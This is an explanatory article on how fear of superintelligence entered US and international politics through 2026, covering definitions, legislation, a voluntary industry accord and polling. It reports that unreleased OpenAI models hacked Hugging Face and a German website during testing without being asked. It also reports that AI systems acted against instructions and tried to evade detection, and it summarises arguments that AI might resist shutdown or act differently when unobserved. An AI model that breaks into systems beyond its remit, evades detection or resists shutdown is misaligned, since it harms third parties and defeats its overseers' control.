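# Superintelligence as a public concern: what it may do to great-power politics and international AI policy

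## What superintelligence means and why states care about it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a system, though the AI systems of late 2026 outdo specialists in some fields. For about sixty years, mostly a few mathematicians, philosophers and programmers discussed the idea. In 2026 it came up in opinion polls, in legislatures, at the UN Security Council and in talks between the presidents of the United States and China. People usually raised it out of fear that AI could outgrow human control or that the wrong country could get superintelligence first.

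It is hard to predict how fear of superintelligence will affect relations between states over the next decade, partly because the term covers several different fears. A government that expects to lose a race has reason to act differently from one that expects an accident, even if ministers in both talk about "superintelligence".

### Four terms

Definitions of superintelligence mostly agree. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for American national security policy, describes it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The range of tasks matters as much as the level of ability, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every living player.

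Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy popularized the term in 2016. The term refers to AI's effect, whereas superintelligence refers to its ability. Competent systems could be transformative without being superintelligent if every factory, laboratory and army ran on them. A superintelligent system would not be transformative if nobody used it. The effect probably matters more to a foreign ministry, since a rival could pull ahead without building a superintelligence.

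Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so the models it covers change as better ones appear. A frontier model can become a cheap one within a year.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them, though definitions vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, keeps the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it limits emergency planning to catastrophes. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines the term more broadly, as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).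 According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the loosest definition includes a chatbot getting round one of its own safety rules.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found no common definition of loss of control clear enough to act on, so it proposed a scale with three levels. "Deviation" causes harm short of national consequences, "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is hard but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption could make people lose control without any machine gaining it. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report, so how broadly the term is defined affects how many incidents they must report.

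### "Super Intelligence" in American official texts

Since September 2026 the US government has used the same word for something much broader. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the new term uses the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. A spam filter fits that definition. Statutes, regulations, contracts and older documents keep their wording.

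The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) puts the deadline at 28 November. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that organisations meanwhile have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not necessarily in all.

US officials do not use the term "superintelligence" consistently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that introduces a supply-chain initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicts that Congress will reserve "SI" for models at or near real superintelligence. If so, Congress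 and the executive branch would use "SI" to mean different things.

A text's date and author are the safest guide to what it means by "superintelligence". In anything from the executive branch after 29 September 2026, "Super Intelligence" means AI. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses the old name, "artificial intelligence", for the same field. The change reached diplomatic texts slightly earlier. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to call the technology "super intelligence" and to hold a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The dialogue is about AI in general. It may cover machines that escape human control, but its title is not evidence that it does. The White House did not specify what would count as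 an "SI incident" for the new channel between the two capitals. The word appears far more often in federal documents from October 2026, but this mostly reflects the change of name rather than official alarm.

The order is celebratory, although Trump has played on the other sense. According to Giella, he said on 4 December, "Sometimes it might be too super," and added that some care was needed.

### Three reasons for states to care

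States care about superintelligence partly because a rival may gain a decisive advantage from it. On this view, the first state to have it could speed up its weapons design, intelligence work, cyber operations and economic growth all at once, and its lead would widen as it used AI to improve AI. This worry assumes that the winner stays in control of the AI, so the resulting policy targets the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a policy modeled on nuclear deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter any aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage it before it succeeds.

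AI may also escape human control, and then it matters much less which country built it. The danger can start in a country's own laboratories. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on a Security Council meeting that September, includes a policy from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that fits this concern. He says companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human aims, monitor it and keep it safe. A government that enforced this rule would sometimes have to stop its own leading company, which it would be very reluctant to do in a race. It would also want its rival to succeed at safety, and might help it do so.

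Researchers disagree about how likely such an escape is. Bengio told the same meeting that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for full loss-of-control scenarios. The two claims are compatible because misbehaviour that people notice and correct falls short of a failure they cannot reverse. The study also recommends continued monitoring of the abilities that would make such a failure possible. Governments also approach the risk differently. South Korea's AI safety institute counts loss of control as part of its job, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

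That American list belongs to a third worry, that misuse may spread to many actors. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI with the skills of a good hacker or virologist would let small groups do what once took a state. This danger grows with the number of people who have a capable model, and the size of the leading country's advantage hardly affects it. The American order of June 2026 is one policy that fits this worry. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to an advanced model 30 days before its release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Defenders can use that time to find and fix their weak points. The early access would do nothing to slow a rival state, and it would help little against a model that had already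 escaped its developer's control.

At the Security Council, Bengio listed misuse, "concentration of power" and loss of control. Concentration of power is close to the fear of a dominant rival but broader, since power can also concentrate in a company or in one's own government. Diplomats have an obvious reason to prefer this neutral phrase, because it doesn't identify any country in the room as the rival.

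### From Good to the 2023 statement

The worry that machines might supplant people is older than computers. Samuel Butler raised it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing cited when he considered whether machines would take control. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, gave the argument its modern form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He supposed a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

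The argument for an intelligence explosion does not establish that each improvement makes the next one as easy as the last. If the difficulty of further improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to make them, or if progress has to wait for chips and experiments, the machines will improve slowly.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built on Good in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. Systems with very different final goals also share some intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, so a machine could resist its makers without malice. The most important idea for relations between states is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one project to dominate the world. Whether any project gets one depends heavily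 on how fast AI improves. If AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leader may be out of reach before a rival can respond. If that takes many years, several states would probably get there at about the same time. Much of the later disagreement about races and treaties is about this difference in speed.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement did not say how AI might cause extinction, how likely that was or what policies should follow, which is presumably why people who disagreed on all three could sign it. It is good evidence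 that prominent people were willing to voice this concern in public, but not that they were right.

### AI in late 2026

Officials now take the idea seriously, probably because of what AI has recently done. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and the systems of late 2026 are well past that level. At the Security Council in September 2026, according to Xinhua, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, described a molecular machine whose discovery the company had announced and which might be a new way to edit genes. Good's argument depends on a narrower skill, AI research, which is largely programming. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in March 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about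 every seven months since 2019. Amodei warned the Council that capabilities could accelerate beyond their developers' ability to control them. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without any constraint. These developments do not amount to an intelligence explosion, but they do mean that people who build AI now treat Good's second step, machines designing better machines, as a practical matter.

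### The actors

Great powers are states that can shape world politics through their own military and economic strength. The two that matter most are the United States and China, and both have companies that build advanced AI. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the US Director of National Intelligence heads this new body, which includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. The two governments differ over who should make rules for AI. At the UN Security Council, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance (*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, The News International, 2026).

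A few companies have an influence over superintelligence policy that private firms seldom have over arms policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek are among the main Chinese developers. These companies learn what their unreleased models can do before any government ministry does. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the US vice president prefers working with them to regulating them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves addressed the UN Security Council.

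Middle powers, such as France, Canada, India and Australia, have real influence but no frontier AI industry to match those of the two leaders. They are exposed to all three dangers but do not control the source of any of them. They usually respond by convening other states. France called the September meeting, and its foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to Shang and Tan (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. Russia does not fit either category well, because it has a great power's nuclear arsenal and a veto but no AI industry near the frontier. Its delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls.

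The international bodies mostly host discussions or pool expertise. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, and a network of national safety institutes works on measurement methods. Unlike most of these bodies, the European Commission's AI Office applies a binding law, the EU's AI Act.

### The kinds of evidence

No one has watched states deal with a superintelligence, so all the evidence on how they would do it is indirect.

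| Kind of evidence | What it can supply | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Political record | Dates, votes, laws, speeches | Politicians' actions are visible; their motives often are not |
| Polls and survey experiments | How many people worry, and about what | Many respondents have barely thought about the question, and worry need not change a vote |
| Diplomatic documents | The exact words states accepted | Vague wording hides disagreement |
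| Measurements of national capability | Comparisons of chips, models and researchers | Inputs are easier to count than power, and the figures age within months |
| Formal models | What follows from stated assumptions | The modeller picks the payoffs, and the payoffs often decide the result |
| Historical cases | Real states under real pressure | Cases are few, and scholars choose them knowing how they ended |
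| Feasibility studies | What inspectors could detect, and at what cost | A workable technique does not make a government willing to sign |
| War games and forecasts | A direct attempt at the coming decade | Players respond to the scenario's design, and most long-range forecasts have no outcome to score yet |

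## How the concern reached national politics, 2023 to 2026

American politicians had been hearing about superintelligence for three years before they began to fight over it, and most of the fighting started in September 2026. The order of events rules out some explanations of why the issue reached national politics when it did.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked AI laboratories to pause training of models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, but none did. In May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state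 AI regulation from a budget bill. That vote is weak evidence of concern about superintelligence, since many senators were defending state laws on matters such as child safety.

On 22 October 2025 the same institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023, this ban had no end date. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio; Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, national security adviser under Obama; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the one-sentence warning of May 2023, did not sign. The statement did not say who would enforce the ban or how to measure consensus. It changed no law, but it shows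 that an alliance of left and right existed nine months before the incident that politicians now cite most.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked the models to attack the company. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, and Hugging Face had reported a security incident the week before (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (CBS News, *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*), though the economic damage was small.

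Congress barely reacted at first. Three members asked for hearings, and 20 representatives signed a letter to the House Speaker. But *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found no committee preparing a hearing as of 4 September. The Senate was in recess, and House leaders had just cut two weeks from the calendar so that members could campaign.

Ajeya Cotra, who had by then investigated the incident for METR, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The figure was an expert's impression and was not based on any measurement. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the affair "another Covid hoax". On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also hacked into a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

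### September 2026

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill against superintelligence on 3 September. Sanders's *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) opens with messages that the OpenAI agents had sent one another. It then cites Amodei, Musk and a July warning from more than 1,000 scientists at AI companies, and argues that society should not let people continue when they admit they are losing control. A week later the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach, which Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes lawmakers' separate demands for information.

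Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on Saturday 12 September (dated partly from Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a group of agents with the same faults but more ability could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

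Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because it is "legally challenging", presumably under competition law.
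3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two of study would be very valuable.

Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman agreed, then clarified that pacing meant progress would continue more slowly than it could, not stop. Some of his staff thought that too weak. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models were becoming so aware of their situation that developers could no longer reliably test how they behave unobserved. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collect these replies in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, along with one from Barack Obama, who wrote that voluntary standards from a handful of companies would not be enough.

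On 15 September Sanders and Bannon spoke at a Washington conference organised by the Future of Life Institute. Both attacked the power of the technology companies and wanted tougher rules, but they disagreed about China. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, giving it no chips and no access to American technology. Americans who agree that AI is dangerous may therefore still want opposite foreign policies, and the number of worried politicians is a poor guide to which policy they will support. The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Hit the brakes*.

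### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy an advanced system. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

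*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more broadly than researchers usually do. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A machine as good as an ordinary professional at most things would qualify, as would a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban certain "precursor" traits, including a system's ability to deceive people or modify its own functions. Some existing models have tried to evade detection in tests, so a strict regulator could apply the ban to systems already in use.

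The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls to prevent its development anywhere. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere oppose a mandatory pause at home without such an agreement, because China could take the lead if it kept going. Sanders answers that a machine beyond human control would threaten everyone, whichever country built it. This answer works only if loss of control is the main danger, so someone who mainly fears a Chinese lead has no reason to accept it.

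Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban.

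### The case against the alarm

Trump responded to the company leaders by posting that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. He argued that whoever wins AI wins, so anything that slows American companies helps China.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, put the opposing case more carefully. He argued that the companies calling for slower frontier development were the ones setting the pace, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they demanded their preferred regulation first, he wrote, people would see this as "an election-season psyop" or a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Vice President Vance made a similar argument, saying that anyone who thinks he is building Frankenstein's monster should stop rather than ask the government for regulation.

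Sacks has a point, since the heads of three leading companies had just agreed in public that they should slow down. But a company that slows alone loses ground to those that don't, and a joint promise needs someone to check it. The charge of capture is harder to settle. Karpf (2026), who unlike Sacks wants firm regulation, also points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's offer to admit evaluators immediately would impose costs on his own company first. That counts somewhat against the charge but doesn't refute it, because a rich company can bear such costs more easily than a small competitor.

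Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, complained on 3 October of "alarmism without solutions". The complaint fits some vaguer warnings but is unfair to Amodei, who had published a plan three weeks earlier. Asked about executives who wanted regulation, Bessent said they should slow down. Stan (2026) also reports, in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, that Bessent had discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier in September. The administration therefore dismissed the alarm at home while treating one of its main subjects as a matter for diplomacy.

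### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. They agreed to set up four layers of control over frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

- controls during training and deployment that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
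- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Under the first layer, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed roughly similar incidents, so this clause reflects the summer's events more clearly than anything else in official American texts.

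The Accord created no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, though the text leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found that those on the signatories' side disagreed about what it meant. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. According to Mascellino, the six firms also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards. They may therefore end up writing the standards that outside auditors use to judge them.

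Congress produced much less. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. That December's defence act required the Pentagon to form a committee on advanced AI, including systems that match human performance on most tasks. Neither law limits what a company may build. Meanwhile, California and New York passed their own laws on frontier AI developers. Irwin counted about eight working weeks left in the Senate's year and six in the House's, and expected the annual defence bill to be the only realistic way to pass AI measures.

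In November Amodei was still outlining a possible federal law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and slower development at the frontier. It also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a position far from Sanders's.

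### The midterm elections

AI was an issue in the campaign for the November midterms, but it probably decided few races. Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, broke with Trump and said that "we must slow down development of AI". Susan Collins, a Republican senator in a tight race in Maine, asked for a balance between promise and risk. In Colorado, a group that Trump funded attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. An argument about AI is not necessarily about superintelligence, since voters may dislike a data centre because of their electricity bills.

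Companies clearly thought the seats mattered. The super PAC Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to oppose candidates who wanted stricter rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Voters cared less about AI, as even Hashim and colleagues, who think Trump's position will hurt him, concede. They note that it ranked only 22nd among voters' issues in September and that Democrats kept campaigning on the cost of living. Even if AI decides no seats, candidates can still change their positions on it if they expect it to matter in the next election.

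### China, the European Union and Britain

Chinese leaders were talking about human control of AI well before the American argument began. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. A framework that China's cybersecurity standards body issued in September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks, though it is only guidance. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the warnings that American company heads gave the Security Council. Its coverage may reflect real concern, but it also suits a government that wants to portray Washington as the obstacle to common rules. Public alarm in China is hard to judge because the authorities limit what people can publish and no opposition party can campaign on the issue.

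China's binding rules mostly concern content rather than loss of control. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep illegal content out of its output, and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an internal test that went wrong, as OpenAI's did in July. Bessent's remark that Chinese models have no guardrails is therefore wrong about political content but closer to the truth about loss of control.

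The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face incident. Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's timetable allows the Commission to fine them from August 2026. Britain has a well-regarded state institute that tests frontier models. The government promised in July 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. That December, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign for binding rules on superintelligence.

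These cases suggest a weaker link between public alarm and legislation. The EU and China had binding rules before the alarm of 2026, while the United States ended with a voluntary accord despite considerable alarm in Washington that autumn.

### Why September 2026?

The Hugging Face incident is the obvious explanation. Hawley was investigating it, and both Sanders and Amodei cited it as a reason to act. The timing fits less well, because OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and Irwin still found Congress quiet more than six weeks later. The trigger may have been the detailed account that investigators published in late August, or simply the Senate's return on 14 September.

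Warnings from company leaders do not explain everything either. The essay of 12 September came after Sanders's announcement and Hawley's investigation, so it cannot have caused them, but it came before Trump's "conspiracy" post and the Accord and probably helped to prompt both. Earlier warnings had far less effect. Kahn (2026) covered a long one in January in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, and in June Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved far too slowly for the technology. In September he could point to a real incident, and his rivals agreed with him.

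Fear of losing jobs is widespread and may have made voters more receptive to concerns about superintelligence. But that fear had been building for years, so it explains why many people were receptive better than it explains the timing. The measures proposed in September were bans, evaluators and audits, which would do little for people who lose their jobs.

The election gave candidates a reason to speak but also drew members of Congress away from the Capitol, so it probably produced more statements and fewer laws. Sacks suspected an election tactic, and the timing of the September essay fits that suspicion. But Amodei published his legislative principles in November and made broader demands than before, which a tactic aimed only at the vote would not require.

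The order of events in a single case can rule out a cause that came too late, but it cannot separate the effects of causes that arrived together. At least two of the causes here share a source, because more capable models made the intrusion possible and also gave company leaders more to worry about. A serious incident in a year with no American election, when company leaders were silent, would be a much better test of how far an accident alone can influence a government.

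## Opinion polls and survey experiments

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and about the same share thought so afterwards. In May 2026, 71% said so in a poll by The Economist and the polling firm YouGov (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The share was also 71% in early October, though that figure covers only registered voters. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (HotHardware, *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*) and was 53% in September (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

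A sudden turn in public opinion is therefore a poor explanation for what politicians did in September. However, other measures may have moved more than these two, as suggested by the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a survey of 18–21 September.

### A new gap between left and right

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

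Other questions show a gap too, but its size varies. In YouGov's September survey, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The difference was much smaller in a poll for Politico that month on whether AI could destroy humanity, with 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that both groups were equally likely to call this outcome almost certain. Republicans may accept that the danger exists but still resist the policy Democrats favor in response.

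The partisan gap may also have grown during 2026. In January, Fox News found Democrats 10 points more likely than Republicans to think the use of AI was moving too quickly. In autumn surveys on the pace of AI, the difference was 22 to 27 points. The pollsters asked different questions, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but Trump's attack on the "conspiracy" against AI would have given his supporters a reason to reconsider.

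### How wording changes the answer

Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%. The table below shows the four autumn polls from that comparison, along with the Politico poll.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
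|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico (by the firm Public First) | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
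| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop, or slow down, "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% move faster |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
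| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

The margins of error run from about 2 to 3.5 percentage points. They cover only chance variation in choosing a sample, and cannot explain a 22-point difference between CBS and Quinnipiac polls a week apart.

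Wording probably explains much of why 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop, compared with only 12% of CBS's. Quinnipiac's question called the systems "powerful" and gave people both a reason to slow down (nobody has evaluated the systems' safety) and an end point for the delay. CBS's question mentioned none of this. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is accordingly about Americans who want to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's result doesn't contradict that, because many people who would stop development until someone has run a safety test might oppose an open-ended ban. Neither question measures support for the Sanders bill, which contains both a pause and a permanent ban.

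Small choices in question design matter too. The Economist/YouGov question mentions only "too quickly" and "too slowly", although people could also answer that the pace was about right. AP-NORC included that middle answer in its question, and somewhat more people chose it. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also offered "not sure", which 16% chose, while 63% answered "too quickly".

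Some poll questions are worded so that caution is almost impossible to reject. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later, rather than develop it quickly and make mistakes. *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024), by the polling company Verasight, reports a survey that gave respondents an argument for each side and let them choose neither. It found that 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% leaned towards speeding up and 29% took neither side. These results are less dramatic but probably closer to what people thought at the time. Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) also reports a low figure, with 44% of those surveyed by its pollster in April 2026 thinking AI was developing too quickly.

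### What people are afraid of

Quinnipiac found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". About half of the 73% were "very" concerned. Because the question was about what "could potentially" happen, respondents could be somewhat concerned and still think the outcome very unlikely.

Politico's poll asked how large the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this outcome almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The 17% is hard to take literally, since people who were almost certain of extinction would presumably rank AI above the price of groceries as a concern, and very few people do. Survey researchers call this expressive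 responding, meaning that people give an extreme answer to convey alarm or dislike. The question also gave no time frame, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next century.

Responses also depend on what the question names as the threat. When YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned.

More people fear the misuse of AI than the loss of control over it. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. A government that acted on this preference would spend more on stopping criminals and terrorists than on restraining its own laboratories. Still, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government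 to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers.

Very few of these polls ask about superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, did so in a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never exist. The two results are close despite the different sponsors, but the 64% includes both people who want to wait for proof and people who want a permanent ban, which would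 require different laws.

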